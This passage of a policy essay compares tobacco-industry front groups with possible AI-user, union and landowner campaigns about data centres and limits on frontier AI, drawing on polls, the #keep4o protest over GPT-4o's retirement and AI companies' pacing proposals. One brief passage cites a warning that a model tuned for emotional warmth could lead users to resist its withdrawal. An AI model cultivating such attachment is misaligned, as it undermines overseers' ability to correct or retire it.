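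It's less clear what the votes mean for frontier AI. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Someone could vote against a local data centre and still use a chatbot without contradiction, because the chatbot works just as well if the data centre is in another county.

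Yet if enough communities refused data centres, they could limit frontier AI more than many safety bills would, since developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train stronger models. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres had about 45% of planned American capacity. Hardly any chatbot users seem to have spoken up for data centres, though some might have been expected to if they highly valued future improvements to their chatbots. However, nobody gave them much reason to connect the two.

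### Construction unions, landowners and towns

Some people, above all construction workers, had a direct interest in data centres being built. The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026) reports that some Nevada unions wanted more projects while others wanted a moratorium. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a similar national split, increasingly between blue-collar and white-collar workers. Electricians can earn good money wiring data centres, while office workers may worry that the AI models run there will take their jobs.

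In September 2026 AI companies and several unions formed a joint group to defend data centres (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). This is probably the American Infrastructure Alliance, which OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank set up to stop states from blocking data centres, according to Cawley (2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*). In public the group talked about standards and guardrails. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* likewise describes a coalition of building unions and businesses that wanted "common-sense" regulation. Philip Morris had promoted accommodation in a similar way.

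Building unions already have members who pay dues and attend meetings, so the free-rider problem is much smaller for them than it was for smokers. AI companies do not have to create these unions or explain to them why they should care. Jacobin argues that public hostility to AI puts construction unions in a strong position to ask companies for safer work and job protection, so companies might have to concede more to win their support.

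They did not win the local votes, though, perhaps partly because the group was only about five weeks old by election day. Construction workers on a project are also usually a small share of a town's voters, and many live elsewhere. A week after the election, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organiser Stephen Lerner urged the whole labour movement to join the opposition. If unions did so, the companies would lose their best-organised allies outside the industry.

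Landowners have even more to gain from a single project, since a developer may pay far more for a field than a farmer would. But only a few people in each town own suitable land, and they have little reason to keep campaigning once they have sold it. Many more people live nearby and get the noise without any payment.

Towns that need tax revenue seemed more likely to support AI companies, and some officials did back projects. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners, all of whom had backed a $1 billion data centre planned by Meta. A billion dollars of new property should have appealed to taxpayers in a city that size, so either they did not expect to see much of the money or they thought the drawbacks outweighed it.

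Texans had a particular reason to doubt the benefits, because the state exempts data centres from its sales tax, which may cost it a projected $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new permits in September, but lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium.

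Construction unions came closest to being a constituency for the AI industry, but their interest is in the building work. A law that stopped companies from training stronger models but let them build data centres to run existing ones would leave many construction jobs in place, so the unions might have little reason to fight it.

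## AI users: attachment, habit and views on regulation

The construction unions had no particular reason to care which AI models the data centres would run, but some ChatGPT users cared so much about one model that they organised to save it, first in August 2025 and again in early 2026. They were opposing OpenAI's plan to retire the model, and nothing suggests that a company paid them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

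OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, after 451 days. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours and gave paying customers the old model back because of their overwhelming requests. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

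The protest worked far faster than any of the tobacco campaigns. Subscribers can cancel the same day, and OpenAI could give in fairly easily because it still had the model.

Users who chose the restored model still did not always get answers from it. In late September OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Paying users complained in a petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, that this took away the control OpenAI had promised them.

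On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. But subscribers had been able to compare it with newer models for six months, and most had evidently switched.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a new revolt by users, partly over the newer model's colder personality. A petition to keep GPT‑4o passed 22,000 signatures, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*, but this time OpenAI went ahead with removing the model. It had given two weeks' notice and argued that its newer models had improved enough to make the change workable.

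OpenAI also came to see some of the attachment as unhealthy. It listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote publicly of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon". A cigarette company is unlikely to have spoken this way about a brand its customers loved.

### Who took part and what they wanted

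Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. The campaign claims over a million posts, which may include the replies and reposts that Wu left out.

These people were committed, writing about ten posts each on average, but there were few of them. If all 6,270 had been Americans, there would have been about 14 in each House district, while some offices heard from 50 callers after TikTok's notice. Wu's search would have missed deleted posts and anyone who protested without the hashtag.

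About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% said no other model was an equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned practical help or a shared working history. These figures are rough, because Wu used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has not finished checking its classifications.

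Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found a similar pattern in 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, so about a third did at least one. Attachment may be less dominant among users in general than among people who post under a hashtag, since someone who used GPT-4o for spreadsheets could switch to another model without posting about it.

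The campaigners directed most of their demands at OpenAI. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, they wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. In a February press release, the #keep4o community (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". By May the #Keep4o Community (2026) was asking OpenAI either to restore the model for paying users or to sell access as an add-on.

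The campaigners also looked to governments for help. They prepared a study of the retirement's effects for state attorneys general and surveyed 645 people for it. They also made a submission to a United Nations discussion on AI governance, according to the forum post *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*. Unlike the smokers' groups, which had asked governments to leave a product alone, these users wanted officials to take their side against the company whose product they used.

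It is unclear whether any of the campaigners opposed legislation, such as bills on companion chatbots, because Wu's study had no category for views on bills. Some would probably have accepted age limits, because the petition *Let Users Choose* offered to restrict GPT-4o to adults and make users responsible for their own conversations. Others might have fought a law requiring chatbots to redirect emotional conversations, since about 21% of the posts with a demand objected to changes in the model's behaviour, including the switching and other safety measures.

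People who love a particular model have more reason to oppose its replacement than to oppose a limit on frontier AI. The campaigners were protesting against an upgrade, and if a law had delayed GPT-5, OpenAI would probably have kept GPT-4o for longer.

But a regulator might order a company to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous. Its users could react much as vapers did to the flavour ban, and the company could put a protest button in the app, as Uber did. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned for emotional warmth could lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

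### How many people are attached to AI

For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. About half used chatbots, mostly to look things up or for work, and a quarter used them every day. Only 10% had used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) counted many more people because it included anyone who used AI for emotional or social purposes. By that definition, 27% of American adults who use the internet were "AI companion users" in May 2026. The label is rather misleading, since 45% of the 1,000 such users surveyed called AI "just a tool", like a search engine or a calculator.

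Rainie and Husser also asked how these people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which helped run the survey, reports that 24% would miss it a lot, 40% would miss it a bit and 36% would not miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6.5% of online adults, or more than 15 million Americans.

That is a larger share than the 4.5% of adults who vaped in 2019, when vapers helped to change President Trump's mind. So in principle there are enough attached users to matter politically. But the vapers faced an imminent ban on a product they used every day, while few proposals for frontier AI would take away an existing chatbot. It's also unclear what attached users think about regulation, because none of the survey's 80 questions dealt with it.

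Adults under 50 are more likely to use AI in this way. Rainie and Husser counted 36% of online adults aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 as companion users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 or over. Among companion users, 20% of those under 45 said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidant, compared with 11% of those 45 or over.

Surveys of teenagers and students give higher figures, but they measure different things. In a 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% did so a few times a month (Malay Mail, 2025). The 72% includes any who tried one just once out of curiosity, which is very different from depending on it. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of 11- to 25-year-olds in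 four European countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

Daily use is a better sign of habit. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language companion apps have 68 million monthly users worldwide and over 16 million daily users. So about a quarter of the monthly users open an app on an average day.

Many of the keenest users are too young to vote, and the calls TikTok users made to Congress showed that congressional offices may give children's views little weight. These users will reach voting age, but they may not stay attached to the same products.

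### What users think about regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the best survey that separates heavy users from other people. In June and July, 1,320 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Use of AI in the past month | Respondents | Too little | About right | Too much |
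|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 253 | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 583 | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 483 | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users were somewhat more satisfied with the present level of regulation, but 63% still wanted more. The eight-point gap between them and non-users could be due to chance in groups of this size. Heavy users were also the least likely to say that the government had done too much. A company looking for people who resent AI regulation would apparently find proportionally more of them among non-users, and these people may dislike government regulation of any kind.

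This is much like the Italian survey in which most smokers wanted more regulation of smoking. The comparison is limited because the Annenberg question did not name any rule, and a user thinking of deepfakes or children's safety may want more regulation without wanting a less capable chatbot.

Other polls had mostly similar results. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 60% wanted more regulation. Both users and non-users preferred more regulation, as did a majority even of people with a favourable view of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, does not break down views on regulation by AI use. But 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults.

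The main exception is a May 2026 poll in which Morning Consult asked people whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. The public preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, but people who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Two-thirds of these heavy users also supported a local data centre.

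This result is useful to AI companies, but people who trust a chief executive do not necessarily oppose regulation, since some chief executives support it. The Washington AI Network released the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included several AI firms and Build American AI.

The two surveys' results differ sharply on data centres. In the Annenberg survey, only 17% of heavy users supported building them nearby and 60% opposed it, almost the same as everyone else. The gap may be partly due to how each survey defined heavy users, since Morning Consult's group was smaller, at 18% of adults, and used AI more often. Another possible reason is that some people in online polls agree with whatever they are asked, which would make them look like both heavy users and enthusiasts. The Annenberg figures are more trustworthy because of how Annenberg recruited its panel, and they fit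 the local votes on data centres much better.

### Whether using AI changes people's minds

AI companies might hope that people will support regulation less as they use AI more. The small differences in the Annenberg survey are consistent with that, but they don't show that using AI caused them.

People who already distrust AI may avoid it, in which case opinion affects use. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Other factors, such as occupation, may affect both use and opinion. A man who works in technology is more likely than average to use AI at work and to earn his living from it, and he might hold the same views if he never used a chatbot. Some people have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required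 it.

In spring 2023, weekly AI users were more likely than the general public to support a pause on advanced AI, according to Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and its regular users probably followed AI news more closely than most people did. Today's users are a much broader group.

National trends are not encouraging for the companies. The Rutgers surveys found that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, while the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that views of AI were worsening as use increased. Young adults use chatbots the most, but Gottfried and colleagues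 found them more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society.

Using AI might still make individuals friendlier to it while news about jobs and electricity bills makes everyone more hostile. A better test would follow the same people over time. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that did this for loneliness, tracking more than 2,000 people's chatbot use and major life events for 12 months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, so it could check whether those who started using AI more had changed their views on regulation, but its published report gives only the average change across the whole panel. An experiment would be better still. For instance, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a free subscription for six months.

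### Users and limits on frontier development

Someone can like ChatGPT, use it every day and still want governments to stop companies from building far more powerful AI. No good survey seems to test whether AI users would oppose such a limit.

The closest evidence on AI users' views of regulation is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. The same share thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

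Daily users seemed less cautious. The three approaches they supported most were all forms of regulation, with rules like those for software ahead of rules like those for medicines and "heavily regulated" development. A pause was among the top three for people who had never used AI, but not for daily users. 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group.

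These answers are hard to interpret. Respondents could support several approaches, and each of the three kinds of regulation must have had at least as much support among daily users as unrestricted development did. Some people may have supported both regulation and unrestricted development, which would suggest that they had not thought much about the choice. Bryson Gillette does not give the share of daily users who supported a pause. The question also did not mention possible drawbacks of a pause, such as a slower search for new medicines, so a pause may have sounded more attractive than it would in a real political fight.

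People who knew more about AI seemed more likely to want limits on it, while frequent users seemed less likely to. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI systems can do. Of those with high scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI to wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49% of those with low scores. An AI company therefore could not assume that its better-informed customers would be its best supporters.

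Gallup found that 71% of people who used generative AI daily considered AI just another technological advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. This belief might make frequent users harder to persuade of the need for limits, because people who see AI mainly as a handy tool may find warnings about catastrophe far-fetched. But they also might not mind if limits made them wait for a better tool.

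In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were unsure. About half of adults used chatbots, so even if everyone who answered "too slowly" was a user, they would make up only about 4% of users. At most about 42% of users could have answered either "too slowly" or "about right", so most must have thought AI was advancing too quickly or been unsure. Daily users' views could be quite different, because there were only about half as many of them and the published figures do not separate their answers.

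## What the cases share, where they differ and how frontier AI compares

Polls show what AI users think of regulation, but not how many would act if a company asked them to. The earlier campaigns are a better guide to that. Some entries in this table, especially in the last column, are judgements because most of the campaigns ran alongside ordinary lobbying.

| Case | What members stood to lose | Did they see themselves as a group? | Who paid | Was the sponsor open? | How organisers reached them | What they won |
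|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds's local groups | Smoking indoors, money through taxes | A small core did | R.J. Reynolds | Rarely | Coupons, meetings, phone calls | Some hospital smoking rooms, perhaps a few delayed ordinances |
| National Smokers Alliance | The same | Hardly | Mostly Philip Morris | Only later | Recruiters in bars, advertisements | Little that we can trace to members |
| Forest | The same | Hardly | Cigarette manufacturers | Yes, in later years | Advertisements, the press | Publicity |
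| Vapers, 2019 | A product they used daily | Yes | Themselves and vaping firms | Mostly | Shops, videos, hashtags | A narrower flavour ban |
| Californian restaurant coalitions | Customers, they feared | As a trade | Tobacco companies | No | Consultants, trade groups | Weaker local laws, but not Proposition 188 |
| Accommodation programmes | Customers, they feared | As a trade | Philip Morris | Partly | Free signs, hotel associations | Probably delays in some countries |
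| Australian retailers | Cigarette sales, display payments | As a trade | Three manufacturers | Yes, but not about their control | Trade associations | Nothing |
| Uber riders, New York | Shorter waits, by Uber's forecast | No | Uber | Yes | The app | Three years' delay |
| Proposition 22 | Rides, drivers' independence | Some drivers did | Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others | Yes | Apps, advertisements | The measure passed |
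| TikTok users | The app, sometimes income | Some did | TikTok | Yes | The app | Nothing in the House |
| Stand With Crypto | Trading choices, coin prices | Some did | Mostly crypto companies | Mostly | Online form | A friendlier law, largely through super PAC money |
| Start-ups against SB 1047 | Cheap open models | Yes | Themselves and investors | Mostly | Investors' networks | Perhaps some influence on the veto |
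| Connected Commerce Council | Cheap online services | No | Amazon and Google | Not to many members | Events, sign-ups | Unclear |
| GPT-4o users | A model they loved | Yes | Apparently nobody | No sponsor | A hashtag | Six more months of access |
| Construction unions | Building jobs | Yes | Members' dues, AI companies | Yes | Existing unions | Nothing in the November votes |

Companies or their investors paid in nearly every case, so money alone does not explain which campaigns succeeded. Openness about the sponsor doesn't explain it either. Uber put its own name on its message and won in 2015, while the restaurant coalitions hid their sponsor and won several local fights. A company seems to need a front group mainly when the public dislikes it, which is also when exposure does the most damage.

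The clearest wins came when members expected to lose something soon and a few people could prevent it. President Trump could refuse to sign the flavour ban, and OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a day. Companies usually lost when the decision went to voters who didn't share the loss. Proposition 22 was an exception, but many of the people who voted on it used the companies' services.

A shared identity helped vapers and GPT-4o users organise themselves. Uber's riders had no such identity, but their emails probably still helped Uber. A shared identity matters less when a company asks supporters for one email than when it asks them for an evening a month.

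### Why AI users might defend the industry

Many smokers wanted to quit, but there is no sign that most AI users want to give up AI. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, and some depend on it for income. A founder whose product runs on someone else's model has as much reason to act as a vape shop owner did. So does a freelancer who can take on more clients with a chatbot's help.

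AI companies can also reach these people at almost no cost. A quarter of American adults is roughly 65 million people. If they phoned Congress at the same rate as TikTok's users in the districts with the most calls, one in 8,000, each House member would get about 19 calls. That is more than the 15 that Reynolds planned for each councillor in Arlington, but fewer than the 50 that did not help TikTok.

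An AI company could target its appeals much better than TikTok did. It may be able to tell which customers run a business, and could ask only them to write to legislators. The chatbot could then help each one write a letter about their own work. Reynolds's coordinators had to give smokers ready-made letters, which look alike, whereas 10,000 letters written with a chatbot could all be different. Legislators might eventually stop trusting letters altogether, but the first campaign to use a chatbot this way could be quite effective.

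Many developers opposed SB 1047 in their own words, so they would not need much help. They could also use a popular argument against the limits OpenAI has proposed on how smart AI may become relative to people, since any law setting such limits could easily be described as the government deciding how clever your assistant can be. Construction unions can make the case against regulation in terms of jobs.

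The argument about China is stronger than any argument the cigarette companies had, because some supporters of slowing down accept part of it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

Opponents of a federal law might also need to persuade only the president, who could veto it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. AI users would not have to win over the public if they could help to keep the president, or a little over a third of the Senate, on their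 side.

### Why they might not

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and even most heavy users want more regulation. A company that asked all its users to help oppose a bill might therefore prompt some of them to write in favour of it.

Politicians may not want the help either. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". After the midterms, a legislator who votes with the AI companies has to consider how an opponent could use that vote against them, as Annie Andrews did with "Data Center Darline".

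Cigarette companies never had customers who feared losing work to the product. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that people resented "AI systems that no one asked for" whose makers say they will automate jobs. People can resent such a system even if they use it every day. An employee whose job requires AI, for example, may worry that it will eventually replace them. Their employer gets much of the benefit and is more likely to join a campaign supporting AI companies.

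Office workers could see a limit on frontier AI as job protection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that one of Amodei's proposals would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Although that delay is short, few people would write to Congress to demand earlier automation.

### Withdrawing a model and delaying the next one

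Smoke-free laws restricted the use of a product people already had. Many limits on frontier AI would instead restrict the development of products that don't exist yet, which should make users harder to organise.

Suppose a bookkeeper's AI model saves her four hours a week, and the next one would save five. If a regulator withdraws the current model for 17 weeks and she has no substitute, she loses 68 hours. She notices on the first morning and knows whom to blame. If a rule instead delays the next model by 17 weeks, she loses one hour a week, or 17 hours. She keeps her current model and may never learn that the better one was late.

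If she can switch to a rival's model that saves her three and a half hours, she loses only eight and a half hours to the withdrawal, half as much as she loses to the delay. She would probably still be angrier about the withdrawal. Many GPT-4o users protested even though OpenAI had given them a replacement that it considered better. The political difference between the two rules thus depends on both the size of the loss and how visible it is.

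Amodei's main proposal for slowing development would be even less visible than the delay in this example. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. The wait would not by itself stop customers from using the new model, so it would affect them only later, when the models after it arrived more slowly.

Lifland expects this to delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

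Other limits could take away something people already use. According to Berkowitz, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Depending on how "most advanced" is defined, the ban could include current models. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases that present an unacceptable risk, and a block could last much longer than four months.

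A company can also make a future loss look like a present one, as Uber did with its forecast of long waits. An AI company could warn people that a law would take away their assistant when it would only delay the next version, and many would probably believe it at first. This claim would be easier to disprove than Uber's forecast because the assistant would still be working the day after the law took effect.

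### What a delay would withhold

A delay can do serious harm even if hardly anyone notices it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the recent debate, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year, or 20 million in four months. If a four-month delay held up treatments that would have saved one in ten of them, two million people would die because of it. That estimate is probably too high, since clinical trials and manufacturing also take time, and faster AI might not bring every treatment forward by the full four months. But even a tenth as many deaths, 200,000, would be terrible.

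A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a delay that caused two million deaths would still save lives on average if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by more than one in 4,000. The case for the delay depends mainly on whether four months would reduce the risk at all. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, and point out that the proposed waiting period is much shorter than that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

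Patients might be the AI industry's best potential allies on this point. Patients with many serious diseases already have organisations, and politicians are reluctant to refuse them. But patients can't name the drug that a delayed model would have discovered, so it is harder for them to campaign against the delay than for the approval of a known drug.

The argument is weaker for price cuts and ordinary improvements. A limit on building stronger models might not stop companies from making current ones cheaper or more reliable, although some of that progress comes from the research that produces stronger models. Amodei expects that with pacing, "Progress will still seem fast". If he is right, most customers would have little to complain about.

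### The split among AI companies

Several leading AI companies have now asked for limits on their most important work. Cigarette companies disagreed about tactics in the fights over indoor smoking, but none asked for stricter laws. The nearest parallel is Philip Morris's later support for the 2009 law that let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Competitors complained that the law would protect the market leader.

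In July 2026, employees of the main AI companies asked the US government, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign.

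The reason the signatories gave resembles the free-rider problem. Each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, because it would fall behind its competitors. A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Californian restaurants had wanted a statewide smoking ban for the same reason.

On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, the waiting period, and evaluators inside companies who would have roughly the same access as employees.

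The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the proposal as one for AI companies to agree among themselves, whereas Amodei wanted a law.

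Brockman had also been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, so the split exists within companies and sometimes within one person's record. But Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI thinks it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so these companies could still unite against a bill like Sanders's.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that the rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups could not. If audits cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for one that takes in $20 million.

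That would be a serious objection if the rules applied to both companies. But most of Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, and a firm that adapts a small model for insurers does not train one. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise. If a legislature lowered the threshold to cover those, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

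Capture also explains the audit proposal better than the waiting period. The cost of audits would hurt small competitors most, but a waiting period would hurt whichever company had the best new model, since it would have to hold that model back from its own research while others caught up. A company trying only to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest that.

In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, saying their proposals would otherwise look like a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Anthropic has since slowed down a little. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial"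 when competitors are only a few months apart.

Lifland estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The delay could still cost the company sales. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise "lame", but the promise goes further than anything a cigarette company did about indoor smoking.

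The split makes it harder to mobilise users against limits in general. OpenAI and Anthropic run two of the most important chatbots, and they would look foolish asking customers to oppose limits that their own leaders have asked for. Some of the investors keenest to stop regulation have no app of their own. However, Meta opposed SB 1047 and can reach huge numbers of people through Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic could also support one bill and ask their users to fight a stricter one.

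### What accommodation would look like for AI

Under an AI version of accommodation, companies would keep building stronger models while taking visible precautions they chose themselves. If the parallel were close, a federal law would also stop states from requiring more.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has some of these features. It was voluntary, although CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that it was presented as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". No new federal laws had followed by early December.

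But the accord went further than a courtesy campaign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes internal and external audits and oversight by company boards, and says the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Philip Morris's programme offered comfort when the dispute was about disease, whereas audits could at least detect the dangers that critics worry about. Whether they do depends on who carries them out and what happens after a bad result.

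The best way to tell a real compromise from a delaying one is to check whether someone outside the company can say no. The accord leaves that decision with the companies, while Amodei's proposed law would give it to the government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

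The compromise should also become stricter if the evidence gets worse. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. OpenAI calls its limits "evolving", which could mean they tighten or rise whenever a company wants to exceed them. In a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the word a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but we can't tell without an agreed measure and someone to enforce it.

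The third test is preemption, which Philip Morris failed by pairing accommodation with laws against stricter local rules. A federal rule that sets a minimum leaves states free to go further, but one that sets a maximum can turn a modest compromise into a lasting barrier to stricter rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a blueprint that one frontier developer published in June 2026. The blueprint would write existing state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. This would keep the present protections, but states could no longer respond first to a new danger.

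Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for narrower preemption, which it says "should be surgical" and cover only the safety functions in the federal law. By November Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

In between, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and might prevent stronger regulation later. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some ideas were too new to turn into legal text.

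That explanation is reasonable for omissions, but less so for a provision that would make a dangerous model harder to stop, which critics said the draft contained. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

In Costa Rica, Philip Morris's voluntary programme became a reason for legislators to reject a stricter law. The most reliable test of the White House accord, though it takes longer than the others, is whether AI companies start citing it as a reason not to pass a binding law. If they do, the accord will serve the same purpose as accommodation, whatever the companies intended when they signed it.

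### Telling a funded group from a front group

Nearly every advocacy group takes money from someone with an interest in its work, so funding alone does not make it a front group. These questions are more useful:

- Does a person whom the group asks to join, sign or vote learn who is paying, without having to look it up?
- Can the funder choose the leaders or approve what they say?
- Has the group ever taken a position that its funder disliked?
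- Could it continue if its largest funder left?
- Do the people it counts as supporters know that it counts them?

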